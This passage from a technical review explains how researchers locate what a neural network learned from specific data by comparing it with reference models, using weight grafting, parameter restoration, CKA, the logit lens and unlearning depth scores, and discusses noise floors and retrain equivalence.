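A graft from the fine-tuned model into the base model may transfer the relation or only the answer format. To distinguish these possibilities, Nief and colleagues grafted weights from their relation model, which was trained on each pair of actors in both orders, into their task model, which was trained on each pair in only one order.

They did this at the last token and divided the attention heads' weights into two groups. The first group determines which earlier tokens a head attends to and what it reads from them. The second, the output matrix, turns what the head has read into the vector the head adds to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the output matrices and MLP blocks worked nearly as well as grafting all the attention and MLP weights, and most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. The first group therefore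 needs to have learned only the task, while the MLP blocks must have learned the relation.

Grafting only the MLP blocks, without the output matrices, lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama, so the output matrices do not fit a simple division between attention and MLP blocks. Nief and colleagues think that fine-tuning changes these matrices to produce a signal that makes the late MLP blocks retrieve the co-star.

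Another experiment combined weights from a base model, the relation model, and a task model trained on the same task with different actors. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the researchers replaced the base model's attention weights with the task model's, and its output matrices and MLP blocks with the relation model's. At the first actor's name, they replaced only the attention weights, again with the task model's. The combination reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. None of the weights used at the actor's name had been trained on the tested pair, so the relation must have come from the output matrices and MLP blocks at the last token. The enrichment route may use different parts, which Nief and colleagues did not try to identify.

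Each MLP block has a matrix that determines how strongly its neurons respond and another that determines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. Grafting either one, together with the output matrices, recovered some of the accuracy, but good performance required both. Simple algebra shows why. If a neuron's activation is a and its output vector is v, it contributes a × v. Suppose learning changes these by Δa and Δv:

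(a + Δa)(v + Δv) = av + Δa·v + a·Δv + Δa·Δv

The last term appears only when both changes are present. If the neuron was originally inactive when the model processed "Tom Cruise" (a = 0), and its output vector originally contained nothing about Josh Hartnett, then only the last term contributes to the model producing Hartnett's name. Grafting either matrix alone would suggest that that matrix had learned nothing.

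The same problem affects whole layers. In the version of the six-layer example where layer 3 also had to learn its translation, grafting layer 2 or layer 3 alone would fail, but grafting both would work. A failed graft is therefore weak evidence that a part holds no learned knowledge. A graft may also fail because the mixture is unlike any model that training produced. Nief and colleagues report that grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on common words such as "the" or on punctuation.

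### Weights and hidden states can point to different parts

*Weight Patching* applied both kinds of intervention to the same pairs of models. Its subject is not facts but instructions, such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. The researchers first found a direction in the instruction-tuned model's hidden states, usually in the middle to late layers, that represents the instruction. They then replaced either the activation or the weights of one attention head or neuron in the base model, and measured

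effect = (similarity after the replacement − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the tuned model − similarity in the base model)

where similarity means how closely the hidden state points in that direction.

For the capital-letters task, replacing activations gave the highest scores to heads in the middle layers, while replacing weights gave them to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the selected heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. The selected neurons did better on both tests. The researchers conclude that early neurons create the signal, which the heads collect and pass on.

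Two features of the method favour this result. For each head, the researchers replaced only two of its four matrices, because some models share the others between heads. The method would therefore miss anything a head had learned through a shared matrix. Replacing one part at a time also favours early layers. An early neuron moved into the base model receives nearly the same input as it did in the tuned model, but a later part may have learned to respond to signals that the base model's earlier layers never produce.

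To support their account, the researchers traced the selected heads' inputs back to neurons. On average, these neurons overlapped by 34% to 37% with those selected by weight replacement, depending on model size. But the tracing also used the weight changes to score neurons, which probably accounts for some of the overlap.

Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model by exact replacement took about 20 days on three GPUs, while a gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds. The estimate found only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons identified by exact replacement. In a 3-billion-parameter model, where the exact test took about 25 hours, the estimate found 80%. Researchers can use the estimate to choose candidates, but it may miss many important neurons in larger models.

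### Putting the original weights back

Parameter restoration applies the same idea to unlearning. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) put original weights back into an unlearned model to find out which changes had suppressed the knowledge. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and OLMo models, with ten familiar subjects for each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. Both unlearning methods they tested fine-tune the model on texts about the subject. They didn't need a reference model because they compared each model before and after unlearning.

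They restored the neurons' output vectors in the MLP blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original model after restoration / distance before restoration)

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' logits over the next 30 tokens. If restoration cuts it from 10 to 2, the recovery is 0.8.

Restoring the output vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every depth in both models. Patching in the original model's attention outputs gave a recovery of at least 0.3 from layer 15 onwards. Patching in the original model's neuron activations in only the last two or three layers gave at least 0.8, and combining the two kinds of patch gave over 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the output vectors and changes how the model retrieves it.

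The failed restoration does not show this by itself. If unlearning has reduced a neuron's activation from 5 to 0, the neuron contributes nothing even with its original output vector. Restoring that vector would therefore recover nothing, whether or not unlearning had also changed it.

The patched activations are better evidence because they worked with the unlearned model's output vectors. Those vectors must still have been usable in the last few layers. But the activations came from a complete run of the original model, whose earlier layers had already recalled the answer, so the result provides little information about the output vectors in the middle layers, where Meng and colleagues placed factual recall.

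It also does not show which weights changed the late activations. The cause could be the matrices that control those neurons, or any earlier layer that now sends them a different input. Restoring these weights as well would help distinguish these possibilities, as would grafting the unlearned model's output vectors into the original model. If the original model could still answer questions about Harry Potter with those vectors, they would still contain what it needs.

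Restoring weights can also show that many changes were unnecessary. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions and then restored the original values of the weights that had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without reducing accuracy, and sometimes accuracy rose by more than 10%. This agrees with Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that large changes are not necessarily the important ones. However, much of the benefit of fine-tuning probably came from learning how to answer questions about facts the models already knew, so the share of unnecessary updates could be smaller when a model learns new facts.

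### Why the models must share a starting point

In all these studies, either both models came from the same base model or one came directly from the other. Grafting relies on this shared origin because it assumes that a given neuron has the same role in both models.

Suppose the two models started from different random weights, and neuron 7 responds to France and neuron 12 to Italy in the reference model, but these roles are swapped in the full model. Both models work equally well. Copying neuron 7 from the full model gives the reference model two neurons for Italy and none for France. The reference model's answers about France may then change, even if the target data had nothing to do with either country.

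Researchers could graft weights between models with different starting points only if they first matched up the models' internal parts. Models with a shared starting point don't need this matching, but grafting between them can locate only what they learned afterwards, because both already have the weights that store any older fact.

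## Can the two models be compared without intervening on them?

Yes, we can run the full model and the reference model separately on the same inputs, then compare their hidden states or gradients layer by layer. This is simpler than patching or grafting, which both create a mixture of two models and test its answers. Some of these layer-by-layer comparisons even work for networks that started from different random weights. Their weakness is that they can find differences in hidden states that don't affect any answer.

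### Memorised images

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. These encoders learn without labels. In one common form of training, the network receives two altered versions of the same picture and learns to give them similar vectors. Such an encoder produces no answer whose probability a researcher could measure, so Wang and colleagues measured how close together the altered versions end up. They compared an encoder trained with an image to a reference encoder trained without it:

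score = (distance in reference − distance in full) / (distance in reference + distance in full)

Each distance is measured between hidden states after a given layer and averaged over random pairs of altered versions. If the distance is 3 in the reference encoder and 2 in the full one, the score is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. Dividing by the sum puts layers with large and small vectors on the same scale. A score of 0 means no memorisation, and a score near 1 means that the full encoder maps the versions to almost the same point while the reference encoder keeps them apart.

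LayerMem is the average of this score over a set of training images. Because memorisation in early layers carries over to later ones, the researchers also report the increase from one layer to the next:

ΔLayerMem(layer l) = LayerMem(layer l) − LayerMem(layer l − 1)

In an eight-layer convolutional network, LayerMem for 100 random training images rose from 0.091 after the first layer to 0.308 after the last. Each layer after the first added between 0.027 and 0.034, with the largest increase at layer 6, so memorisation was spread almost evenly even though the last layer had the highest score. For the 50 most memorised images, which tend to be unusual, the score rose from 0.144 to 0.817, and every layer again contributed.

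Wang and colleagues don't give an increase for the first layer. But both encoders receive the same pixels, so the score before that layer would be 0 and its increase would be 0.091, nearly three times the largest later increase. This fits their other finding, from a measure that needs no reference encoder, that even the first layer contains units that respond strongly to one particular image.

Of the 100 images with the highest scores in layer 1, only 16 were among the top 100 in layer 8. A small increase in the average may therefore hide large increases for some images and decreases for others.

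Memorisation also grew with depth in a small vision transformer, and more in the MLP blocks than in attention. In the last of its 12 layers, the increase was 0.022 for the MLP block and 0.010 for attention. As a check, Wang and colleagues replaced layers of the convolutional network with layers trained on another dataset. Replacing the layers that memorised most caused the largest loss of accuracy on the original dataset. This shows that those layers matter for the dataset as a whole, but not that they store individual images.

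### Wrong labels in text classifiers

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested both observation and intervention on the same models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks after randomly changing the labels of 15% of the training examples, so that the models would have to memorise them. The reference models learned from the same texts with the original labels, so the target data consists only of the wrong labels.

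Two of their methods intervened on the models. One swapped layers between the two models, which is a form of weight grafting, and the other reset layers to their pretrained weights and retrained them on correctly labelled examples. The other two methods only observed the full model. In one, a probe at each layer predicted whether an example's label had been changed, and the researchers attributed memorisation to the layers where these predictions improved. In the other, they used gradients to estimate how much each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels.

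Dankers and Titov tested the methods on models in which the task with wrong labels could change only two neighbouring layers, while a different task trained the whole network. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of those two layers highest. Probing and gradients did so just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. On Pythia, gradients did only slightly better than guessing. They caution that this test favours swapping and retraining, which also treat layers as separate units, so these two methods may be less accurate when all layers learn together.

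In models where every layer could change, no single layer held the wrong labels. Replacing any one layer usually caused less than 15% of the errors caused by replacing all 12. Swapping and retraining located the wrong labels mostly in early layers, while probing gave more weight to deeper ones.

The researchers explain why early layers matter by tracking where examples lie between the centres of two classes. Mislabelled examples start near their true class and move gradually towards the assigned one from layer to layer, so an intervention works best before they have moved far. A probe may keep improving as long as the examples keep moving, which would explain why it favours deeper layers. Memorisation also involved later layers on tasks where the model generalised better to new examples.

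### Classes the reference model never saw

Much of the work on vision models concerns class unlearning, in which the target data is every image of one class, such as aeroplanes. The reference model learns only the other classes. Researchers then test how well each model's hidden states distinguish aeroplanes from everything else.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the class. To estimate it at a given layer, they froze the network up to that point and trained new versions of the remaining layers to recognise the class. If I stands for the mutual information at one layer, their Information Difference Index is

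index = sum of (I in unlearned − I in reference) / sum of (I in full − I in reference)

where both sums run over the layers. An index of 1 means that the unlearned model's states reveal as much about the class as the full model's do, and 0 means that they reveal as little as the reference model's. On CIFAR-10, the unlearning method SALUN scored 0.936 and another, SCRUB, scored −0.056, although both had removed the class almost completely from the model's answers. Jeon and colleagues also retrained only a network's last layer, which took 6.2 seconds. The result did well on standard tests of outputs, but its index is 1 by definition because its hidden states are those of the full model.

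The index is less suited to finding where a model learned something. A picture of an aeroplane already contains the information needed to identify its class, and no layer can add information about the picture that its input lacks, so the measured information falls with depth. If the two models differ at some layer, the reference model has discarded information that the full model keeps, but the full model may have learned to recognise aeroplanes at a different layer.

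A linear probe's score on the full model is also hard to interpret without the reference model's score, because a retrained model's states can carry information about a class left out of its training data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, froze each network and trained a new final layer on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The new layer recognised 98.2% of the target images with the full model's states and 45.1% with a retrained model's, compared with 10% for guessing. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) likewise reports that the missing class remained linearly separable in a retrained model. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, found that the missing classes were easier to recognise in more accurate retrained models. Features learned from birds and ships, for instance, may also help to identify aeroplanes.

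A low probe score can also result from general damage. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, account for this with a measure they call selectivity, which Hatami and colleagues calculate at each layer as

selectivity = loss of separability of the target class − loss of accuracy on the other classes

Both losses are relative to the full model. If a probe's AUROC for the target class falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while accuracy on the other classes falls from 0.90 to 0.85, selectivity is 0.15 − 0.05, or 0.10. Many existing unlearning methods had selectivity near or below zero. Some had mainly lowered the output layer's bias for the target class, a number added to that class's logit. In one network, lowering this number by 5.5 left accuracy at 19% on frogs and 90% on the other classes, without changing any hidden state.

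### Three ways to compare layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same set of inputs. For each model, a researcher subtracts the average hidden state at a layer, then makes a table of the dot products between the states of every pair of inputs. CKA is the similarity of the two tables:

CKA = sum of (entry in table A × matching entry in table B) / (size of A × size of B)

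The size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale. Individual neurons don't have to match, so the measure is suitable for networks with different starting weights.

The arrangement of inputs depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most. Suppose the full model's states vary along two independent directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and the reference model lacks the second direction. The CKA is still 10² / (√(10² + 1²) × 10), or 0.995. If the second direction carries the fact, its absence lowers CKA by only about 0.005.

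CKA can detect larger differences. Yong and colleagues compared a full model with ten models retrained without one class. On images of that class, the average CKA between the full model and the retrained models was 0.580 just before the output layer. Pairs of retrained models mostly scored between 0.777 and 0.836. The variation among these pairs is the noise floor, and the full model is clearly outside it. At the three earlier layers measured, the full model and a retrained one had a CKA of about 0.9. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that early layers stay similar while later ones differ. This similarity does not prove that the early layers learned nothing from the target data, as the example with two directions shows.

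A low CKA does not show that knowledge remains, either. The model unlearned with SCRUB had a CKA of 0.517 with the retrained models, lower than the full model's, but a linear probe recognised the missing class about as poorly from its states (46.0%) as from a retrained model's (45.1%). Unlearning had changed the states without making them resemble those of a model that never saw the class. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses CKA and Fisher information to compare an unlearned model only with the original, which shows how much the model has changed but not whether it has become more like the reference model.

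Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. For a given text, it is roughly

Fisher information of a weight = average of (change in log-probability per unit change in the weight)²

When a model already predicts an answer with near certainty, changing its weights can improve the prediction very little, so its Fisher information on that answer tends to be low. To compare models on this basis, Lee and colleagues select the 0.1% of weights in each layer whose Fisher information in the reference model most exceeds that in the full model. They then average the unlearned model's Fisher information over these weights. The score is 0 if this average is at the full model's level and 1 if it has reached the reference model's.

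For the logit lens, they apply the full model's output step to the hidden states of all three models and read off the log-probability of the key phrase. At each layer, they calculate

gap = ln p from the full model's state − ln p from the other model's state

The logit-lens measure divides the unlearned model's gap by the reference model's, limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, and averages over layers, as the Unlearning Depth Score does. The only difference is that patching sends each layer's state through the rest of the full model, while the logit lens sends it straight to the output step.

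### A test of 20 measures

Lee and colleagues compared these three measures, the Unlearning Depth Score, and 16 measures based on outputs. To test whether each measure detects knowledge, they used the 30 Llama models trained with TOFU's target data and the 30 trained without it. They calculated the AUC, which is the AUROC used earlier for probes, over 900 pairs of models.

They then tested stability on 150 models produced by eight unlearning methods. One test stored the weights with only four bits each. The other trained the models on the target data for one more pass and compared the change in the score with the change for the reference model:

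stability = 1 − |change in unlearned − change in reference| / (|change in unlearned| + |change in reference|)

If the changes are 0.3 and 0.1, stability is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table also gives the time needed to evaluate one model.

| Measure | AUC | Stability with four-bit weights | Stability after retraining on target data | Seconds, 1 billion parameters | Seconds, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
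| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 2.4 | 13.1 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 25.8 | 211.7 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 6.9 | 26.0 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 19.1 | 184.1 |

CKA ranked the pairs only somewhat better than chance. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's overall arrangement of inputs can change without any loss of knowledge, and even a short round of training changes it, which explains the very low stability. Their conversion of CKA into a score probably adds to the problem. The score measures how much of the gap between the full model's CKA with the reference model and a perfect 1 has closed, but even two models that both lack the target data have a CKA below 1. With the averages from Yong and colleagues, a properly retrained model would score only (0.800 − 0.580) / (1 − 0.580), or 0.52.

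Fisher information did slightly better. Lee and colleagues think it is weak because gradients depend on the course of training as well as on what a model knows. Of two models that know the same facts, for example, the one trained longer may have smaller gradients. Rounding the weights also distorts gradients, which is why its stability was low in that test.

The logit lens and the Unlearning Depth Score both test directly for the answer, which is probably why they separated the models so much better. The gap of 0.044 between their AUCs could be partly due to chance. By a standard approximation, with two groups of 30, the standard error is about 0.036 for an AUC of 0.927 and about 0.022 for one of 0.971. Both measures were compared on the same models, which makes the gap somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest. The truth ratio, the best measure based on outputs, reached an AUC of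 0.947, but its stability after retraining was only 0.234.

The winning measure's developers also ran the test, on one benchmark and one model with 1 billion parameters. They replaced an earlier stability formula with their own, which was sensible because the old one rewarded scores that fell because the model had become worse at writing. They also calculated each measure's stability on a different set of models, using only those that the measure classified as unlearned. An independent test on other data could rank the measures differently.

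More importantly for localisation, the AUC evaluates a single score for the whole model, so a measure could separate the two groups perfectly and still assign the knowledge to the wrong layers. Dankers and Titov's control comes much closer to testing whether the layers are right, because they decided in advance which layers could memorise.

### Erased according to one measure, intact according to another

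The 60 models in the separation test had either learned the facts or never seen them. Lee and colleagues show that the logit lens can go wrong in another way in an unlearned model. In the worked example of the Unlearning Depth Score, for the answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave a score of 0.801, suggesting that unlearning had erased most of the fact, while patching gave 0.209.

| Layer | Logit lens gap, reference model | Logit lens gap, unlearned model | Logit lens ratio | Patching ratio |
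|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 | below threshold |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the phrase was harder to read from the unlearned model's state than from the state of the reference model, which had never learned it. But at layer 15, the unlearned model's gap had shrunk to 0.436, much smaller than the reference model's. The information must still have been in the network at layer 13, either at another token or in a form that the output step could not decode.

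Patching helps distinguish these possibilities. When the full model's last two layers received the unlearned model's state from layer 13, the phrase lost only 23% as much log-probability as it did with the reference model's state. The full model's other tokens were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The unlearned model's state must have contained the phrase or some cue that helped the later layers retrieve it. Lee and colleagues suggest that unlearning had rotated or distorted the vectors, and that the remaining layers could correct for this while the fixed output step could not.

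Layer 15 is the last layer, so patching there is the same operation as the logit lens, and the two ratios are identical.

### When a cheaper comparison is enough

The logit lens is about three times as fast as the Unlearning Depth Score on the smallest model and seven times as fast on the largest. Both take very little time compared with training a reference model, so the difference in speed matters mainly when evaluating hundreds of models or facts. In that case, the logit lens works well as a first pass. If it reads the answer from an unlearned model's state as easily as from the full model's, the state still contains the answer and patching is unnecessary. If it finds nothing, patching is needed to check whether later layers could still recover the fact.

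CKA is the fastest method, but it suits the different task of finding where two networks differ most overall. It is most useful when the target data is large, such as an entire class of images, and when several retrained models are available to establish the noise floor. It is a poor choice for single facts. LayerMem remains useful for encoders that produce no answer to patch towards. Fisher information was slower and less accurate than patching in this test.

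## When does a difference from the reference model not mean knowledge?

Comparisons with a reference model usually assume that the reference model lacks the knowledge, that it differs from the full model only in the target data, that no other reference model would be equally valid, and that the two models' hidden states use the same coordinates. If any of these assumptions is false, a layer may appear to hold knowledge that it lacks, or the comparison may miss knowledge that is there.

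### Models that complete text they never saw

A model can sometimes write a text it was not trained on. Huang and colleagues found that 94% of the sequences memorised by their largest Pythia model appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples. Most of the other 6% followed a template or continued a pattern.

| Type | Share | Why the model could produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the variable parts |
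| Variation | 21% | The training data contains other versions with different spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a numbered list or a repeated phrase |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns by a rule that the prompt reveals |

The model had memorised the variations in the ordinary sense, but a search for exact copies had undercounted how often they appeared in its training data. The other three types require little or no memory of the particular text.

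Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They put a new passage into one training batch of a Pythia model, trained it for 200 steps and checked every 10 steps how much of the passage it could reproduce. With batches of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens at its peak. The number fell as batches grew, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. They conclude that models of up to this size are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure. Much larger models might be able to. If a Pythia model seems to have learned a passage from a single document, it is more likely that the training data contained other copies or that the model can infer the text.

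Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Given the first 25 tokens of a page, the 1.6-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 pages. They then deleted every occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. This kind of reference model is the most faithful and takes the most compute, yet the new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

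Liu and colleagues searched the original data for texts similar to a random sample of these sequences. They found near-duplicates every time, and no case in which the model had creatively reinvented a text. One sequence came from a page about the Irish surname McSweeney and continued with questions about the family's crest and coat of arms. The same website repeats these questions for other surnames.

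A stricter filter removed more of this knowledge. When Liu and colleagues deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences. Most of the sequences it still completed were patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also deleted 31% of all the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. It therefore makes the first assumption safer but the second one false, because a reference model trained on the remaining data differs from the full model in far more than the target data.

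Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. It completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although it had never seen them verbatim. The two percentages depend on which sequences the researchers chose, so OLMo-2's higher percentage does not mean that it is better at reconstruction.

A model can also learn to reproduce a text from fragments of it. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could write out one of the texts after fine-tuning on copies of it with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. They created this case deliberately and found nothing like it in ordinary data. Still, deleting a leaked document may not prevent a model from learning it if many partial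 quotations remain.

When the reference model can produce the answer, patching its hidden states into the full model barely lowers the answer's log-probability. Suppose the full model gives a name a probability of 90%. If the reference model gives it 1%, patching after the last layer lowers the log-probability by about ln(90/1), or 4.5. If the reference model has learned the name from a near-duplicate and gives it 80%, the drop is only ln(90/80), or 0.12. The full model may store the name in the same layers in both cases, but patching barely reveals it in the second. This affects every study of this kind to a lesser degree, since reference models guess many tokens correctly. Kim and colleagues, for example, measured 61% accuracy.

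A small drop is the right result for someone who wants to know what the target data added, because the model would have known the name anyway, but it misleads someone who wants to stop the model from revealing the name. Liu and colleagues make the same point about unlearning, noting that even perfect retraining may not stop a model from producing a text.

Before patching anything, researchers can check whether the reference model can already predict the target text. If it gives the target text a much higher probability than it gives to similar texts that neither model saw, it probably learned from a source that the researchers failed to delete, and they should add that source to the target data. If it gives all of these texts a high probability, it can infer them. Deleting more data then won't help unless it removes general skills, so the researchers need facts that are harder to guess.

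### Differences that come from chance

Two models trained on the same documents can still differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and how the documents are shuffled into batches.

Within each size, the models mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often disagreed about individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5:

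kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each choose among four options equally often, they would agree by chance on 25% of the questions. A kappa of 0.5 then means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions and disagree on the other 37.5%. So if a full model answers a question correctly and a single reference model does not, the difference could easily be unrelated to the target data.

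Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers. Their training error jumped suddenly, and on some tests their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. A researcher who used one of these two as the only reference model would find differences from the full model that were not caused by missing text.

These figures probably overstate the problem when the reference model and the full model are fine-tuned from the same base. The two models then share their starting weights and all of pretraining, so chance affects only fine-tuning. They can still differ in the order of examples and the number of steps.

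The comparison can also mix several changes to the data, as with the Hubble models. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, using data such as invented facts, maths problems and poisoned documents. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. When they continued training an existing checkpoint with data from the experiments, the experiments had a negligible influence on one another's results. As with Hubble, this supports comparing answers on one experiment at a time, but does not show which experiment changed a given layer.

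### Measuring the noise floor

Patching, like CKA, has a noise floor. To measure it, researchers need to take several reference models trained with different seeds and apply the same method to them as to the full model.

In this invented example, a researcher has one full model and five reference models, and wants to know which layers carry a fictional author's name. She patches hidden states from reference model 1 into the full model and the other four reference models. The table shows how much this lowers the log-probability of the name.

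| State patched after | Full model | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 | Reference 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

At layer 6, the full model's drop of 0.07 is above the Unlearning Depth Score's threshold of 0.05, so the layer would count as encoding knowledge. But reference model 4, which never learned the name, has a drop of 0.09 at the same layer, so the full model's drop there can't be distinguished from noise. At layer 12, the full model's drop is about eight times the largest drop in any reference model.

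*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests a formula for such comparisons. It gives the probability of a result at least this large if nothing but chance is involved:

p = (1 + number of chance results at least as large as the real one) / (number of chance results + 1)

For layer 6, p = (1 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.4. For layer 12, p = (1 + 0)/(4 + 1), or 0.2, which is above the usual limit of 0.05 even though the effect is large. The formula depends only on how many chance results reach the real one, not on how far the others fall short. To reach 0.05, the researcher would need 19 reference models in addition to the one that supplies the hidden states. With fewer, she has to assume something about how the chance results are distributed.

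*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks, such as a network given new random weights, to measure what a method finds by chance. This can reveal a method that finds structure in any network. A trained reference model is a stricter comparison for localisation, because it has learned everything except the target data.

Testing many layers and facts also produces false findings. Testing 400 facts in each of 16 layers requires 6,400 comparisons. If 5% of them exceed the limit by chance alone, about 320 will look like knowledge.

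Reference models may also understate the noise in a patching experiment. They give the correct name a low probability, so a mismatched hidden state can't lower it much. The same mismatch could cause a larger drop in the full model, where the probability starts high. A second control, which needs no further training, tests for this by patching the reference model's states into the full model on facts that both models learned. If patching layer 6 lowers the probability by 0.07 for the target facts and 0.06 for these shared facts, nearly all of the drop for the target facts comes from the mismatch between the models.

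A single random control is not enough either. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing selected attention heads with removing randomly chosen ones from the same layers. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the first random choice gave a value of 36.05%, but eight more averaged 8%. The researchers could not find out why the first choice was so unusual.

A difference can come from the measuring tool rather than the models. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break hidden states down into features, directions that researchers hope to interpret individually. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that when researchers trained the same kind of autoencoder again with a different seed, 91.8% of features had a match in autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54.5% did in those with 32,768. So if a researcher trains a large autoencoder on each of two identical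 models, nearly half the features in one autoencoder might have no match in the other.

### The threshold of the Unlearning Depth Score

To set their threshold of 0.05, Lee and colleagues compared six thresholds by the number of facts that had no knowledge-encoding layer and so had to be left out of the score. They did not derive the threshold from a noise floor.

| Threshold | Average number of knowledge-encoding layers, out of 16 | Facts left out, of 400 |
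|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 13.2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 12.4 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 11.8 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 10.9 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 9.6 | 14 |

They chose a cutoff of 0.05 because the number of excluded facts stayed at 6 between 0.03 and 0.05 and then rose to 14. This sensibly avoids dividing by tiny numbers while losing few facts, but it does not establish that a drop of 0.06 is more than noise.

The first row contains some indirect evidence. If the drops were noise, equally likely to be positive or negative, about 8 of the 16 layers would pass a threshold of zero, but 14.4 did. Patching in the reference model's state therefore nearly always lowers the probability of the answer. Missing knowledge would have this effect, but so would a slight mismatch between the models, which tends to disturb any confident prediction.

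The choice of threshold matters little for the score, because each layer's weight is proportional to its drop, and layers near the threshold have small drops. It matters more for localisation, because the claim that a fact occupies 11 layers rather than 10 or 13 depends on the threshold, which nobody has compared with chance. For another test, Lee and colleagues used 30 models trained without the target data, and these models could supply a noise floor for each layer.

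The reference model scores 1.000 by construction, so its score does not show what an independent model trained without the target data would score. Such a model would usually score below 1 by chance, because the ratio at each layer is capped at 1. Suppose a second reference model causes 80% of the first one's drop for half the facts and 120% for the other half. The average is 100%, but the cap reduces 120% to 100%, so the second model scores 0.9 even though it has learned no more about the target data than the first.

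Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the shortfall can be larger. A cutoff of 0.77 best separated the 30 models with the target data from the 30 without it, though some models still fell on the wrong side. They propose this cutoff as the practical limit for calling a fact erased, so a score of 0.85 is not good evidence that 15% of the knowledge remains.

### One reference model or many

Even if training involved no randomness, the target data may not determine a single correct reference model. Companies usually train models in stages, for example on web text, then on instructions, then on refusals of dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models that go through the same stages in different orders.

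Their subject is retrain equivalence, the goal that an unlearned model should make the same predictions as one retrained without the target data. They measure the distance between two models as

d = average over test inputs of (difference between the models' predictions)²

and count two models as equivalent if d is at most some small number ε. They consider only local unlearning methods, which change the model using nothing but gradients computed on the target data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes ordinary training steps in reverse and so makes the model worse on the target data.

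Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model learns dataset A and then B, the other B and then A. At each stage, a penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two orders end with different weights. Both models then unlearn the same target data, which consists of k inputs X with correct outputs y. Each step changes a model's weights w by

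change in w = (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where η is the step size. The outputs y are the same for both models, so they cancel when we subtract one model's update from the other's. The gap between their weights after t steps is therefore

gapₜ = (I + M)ᵗ gap₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

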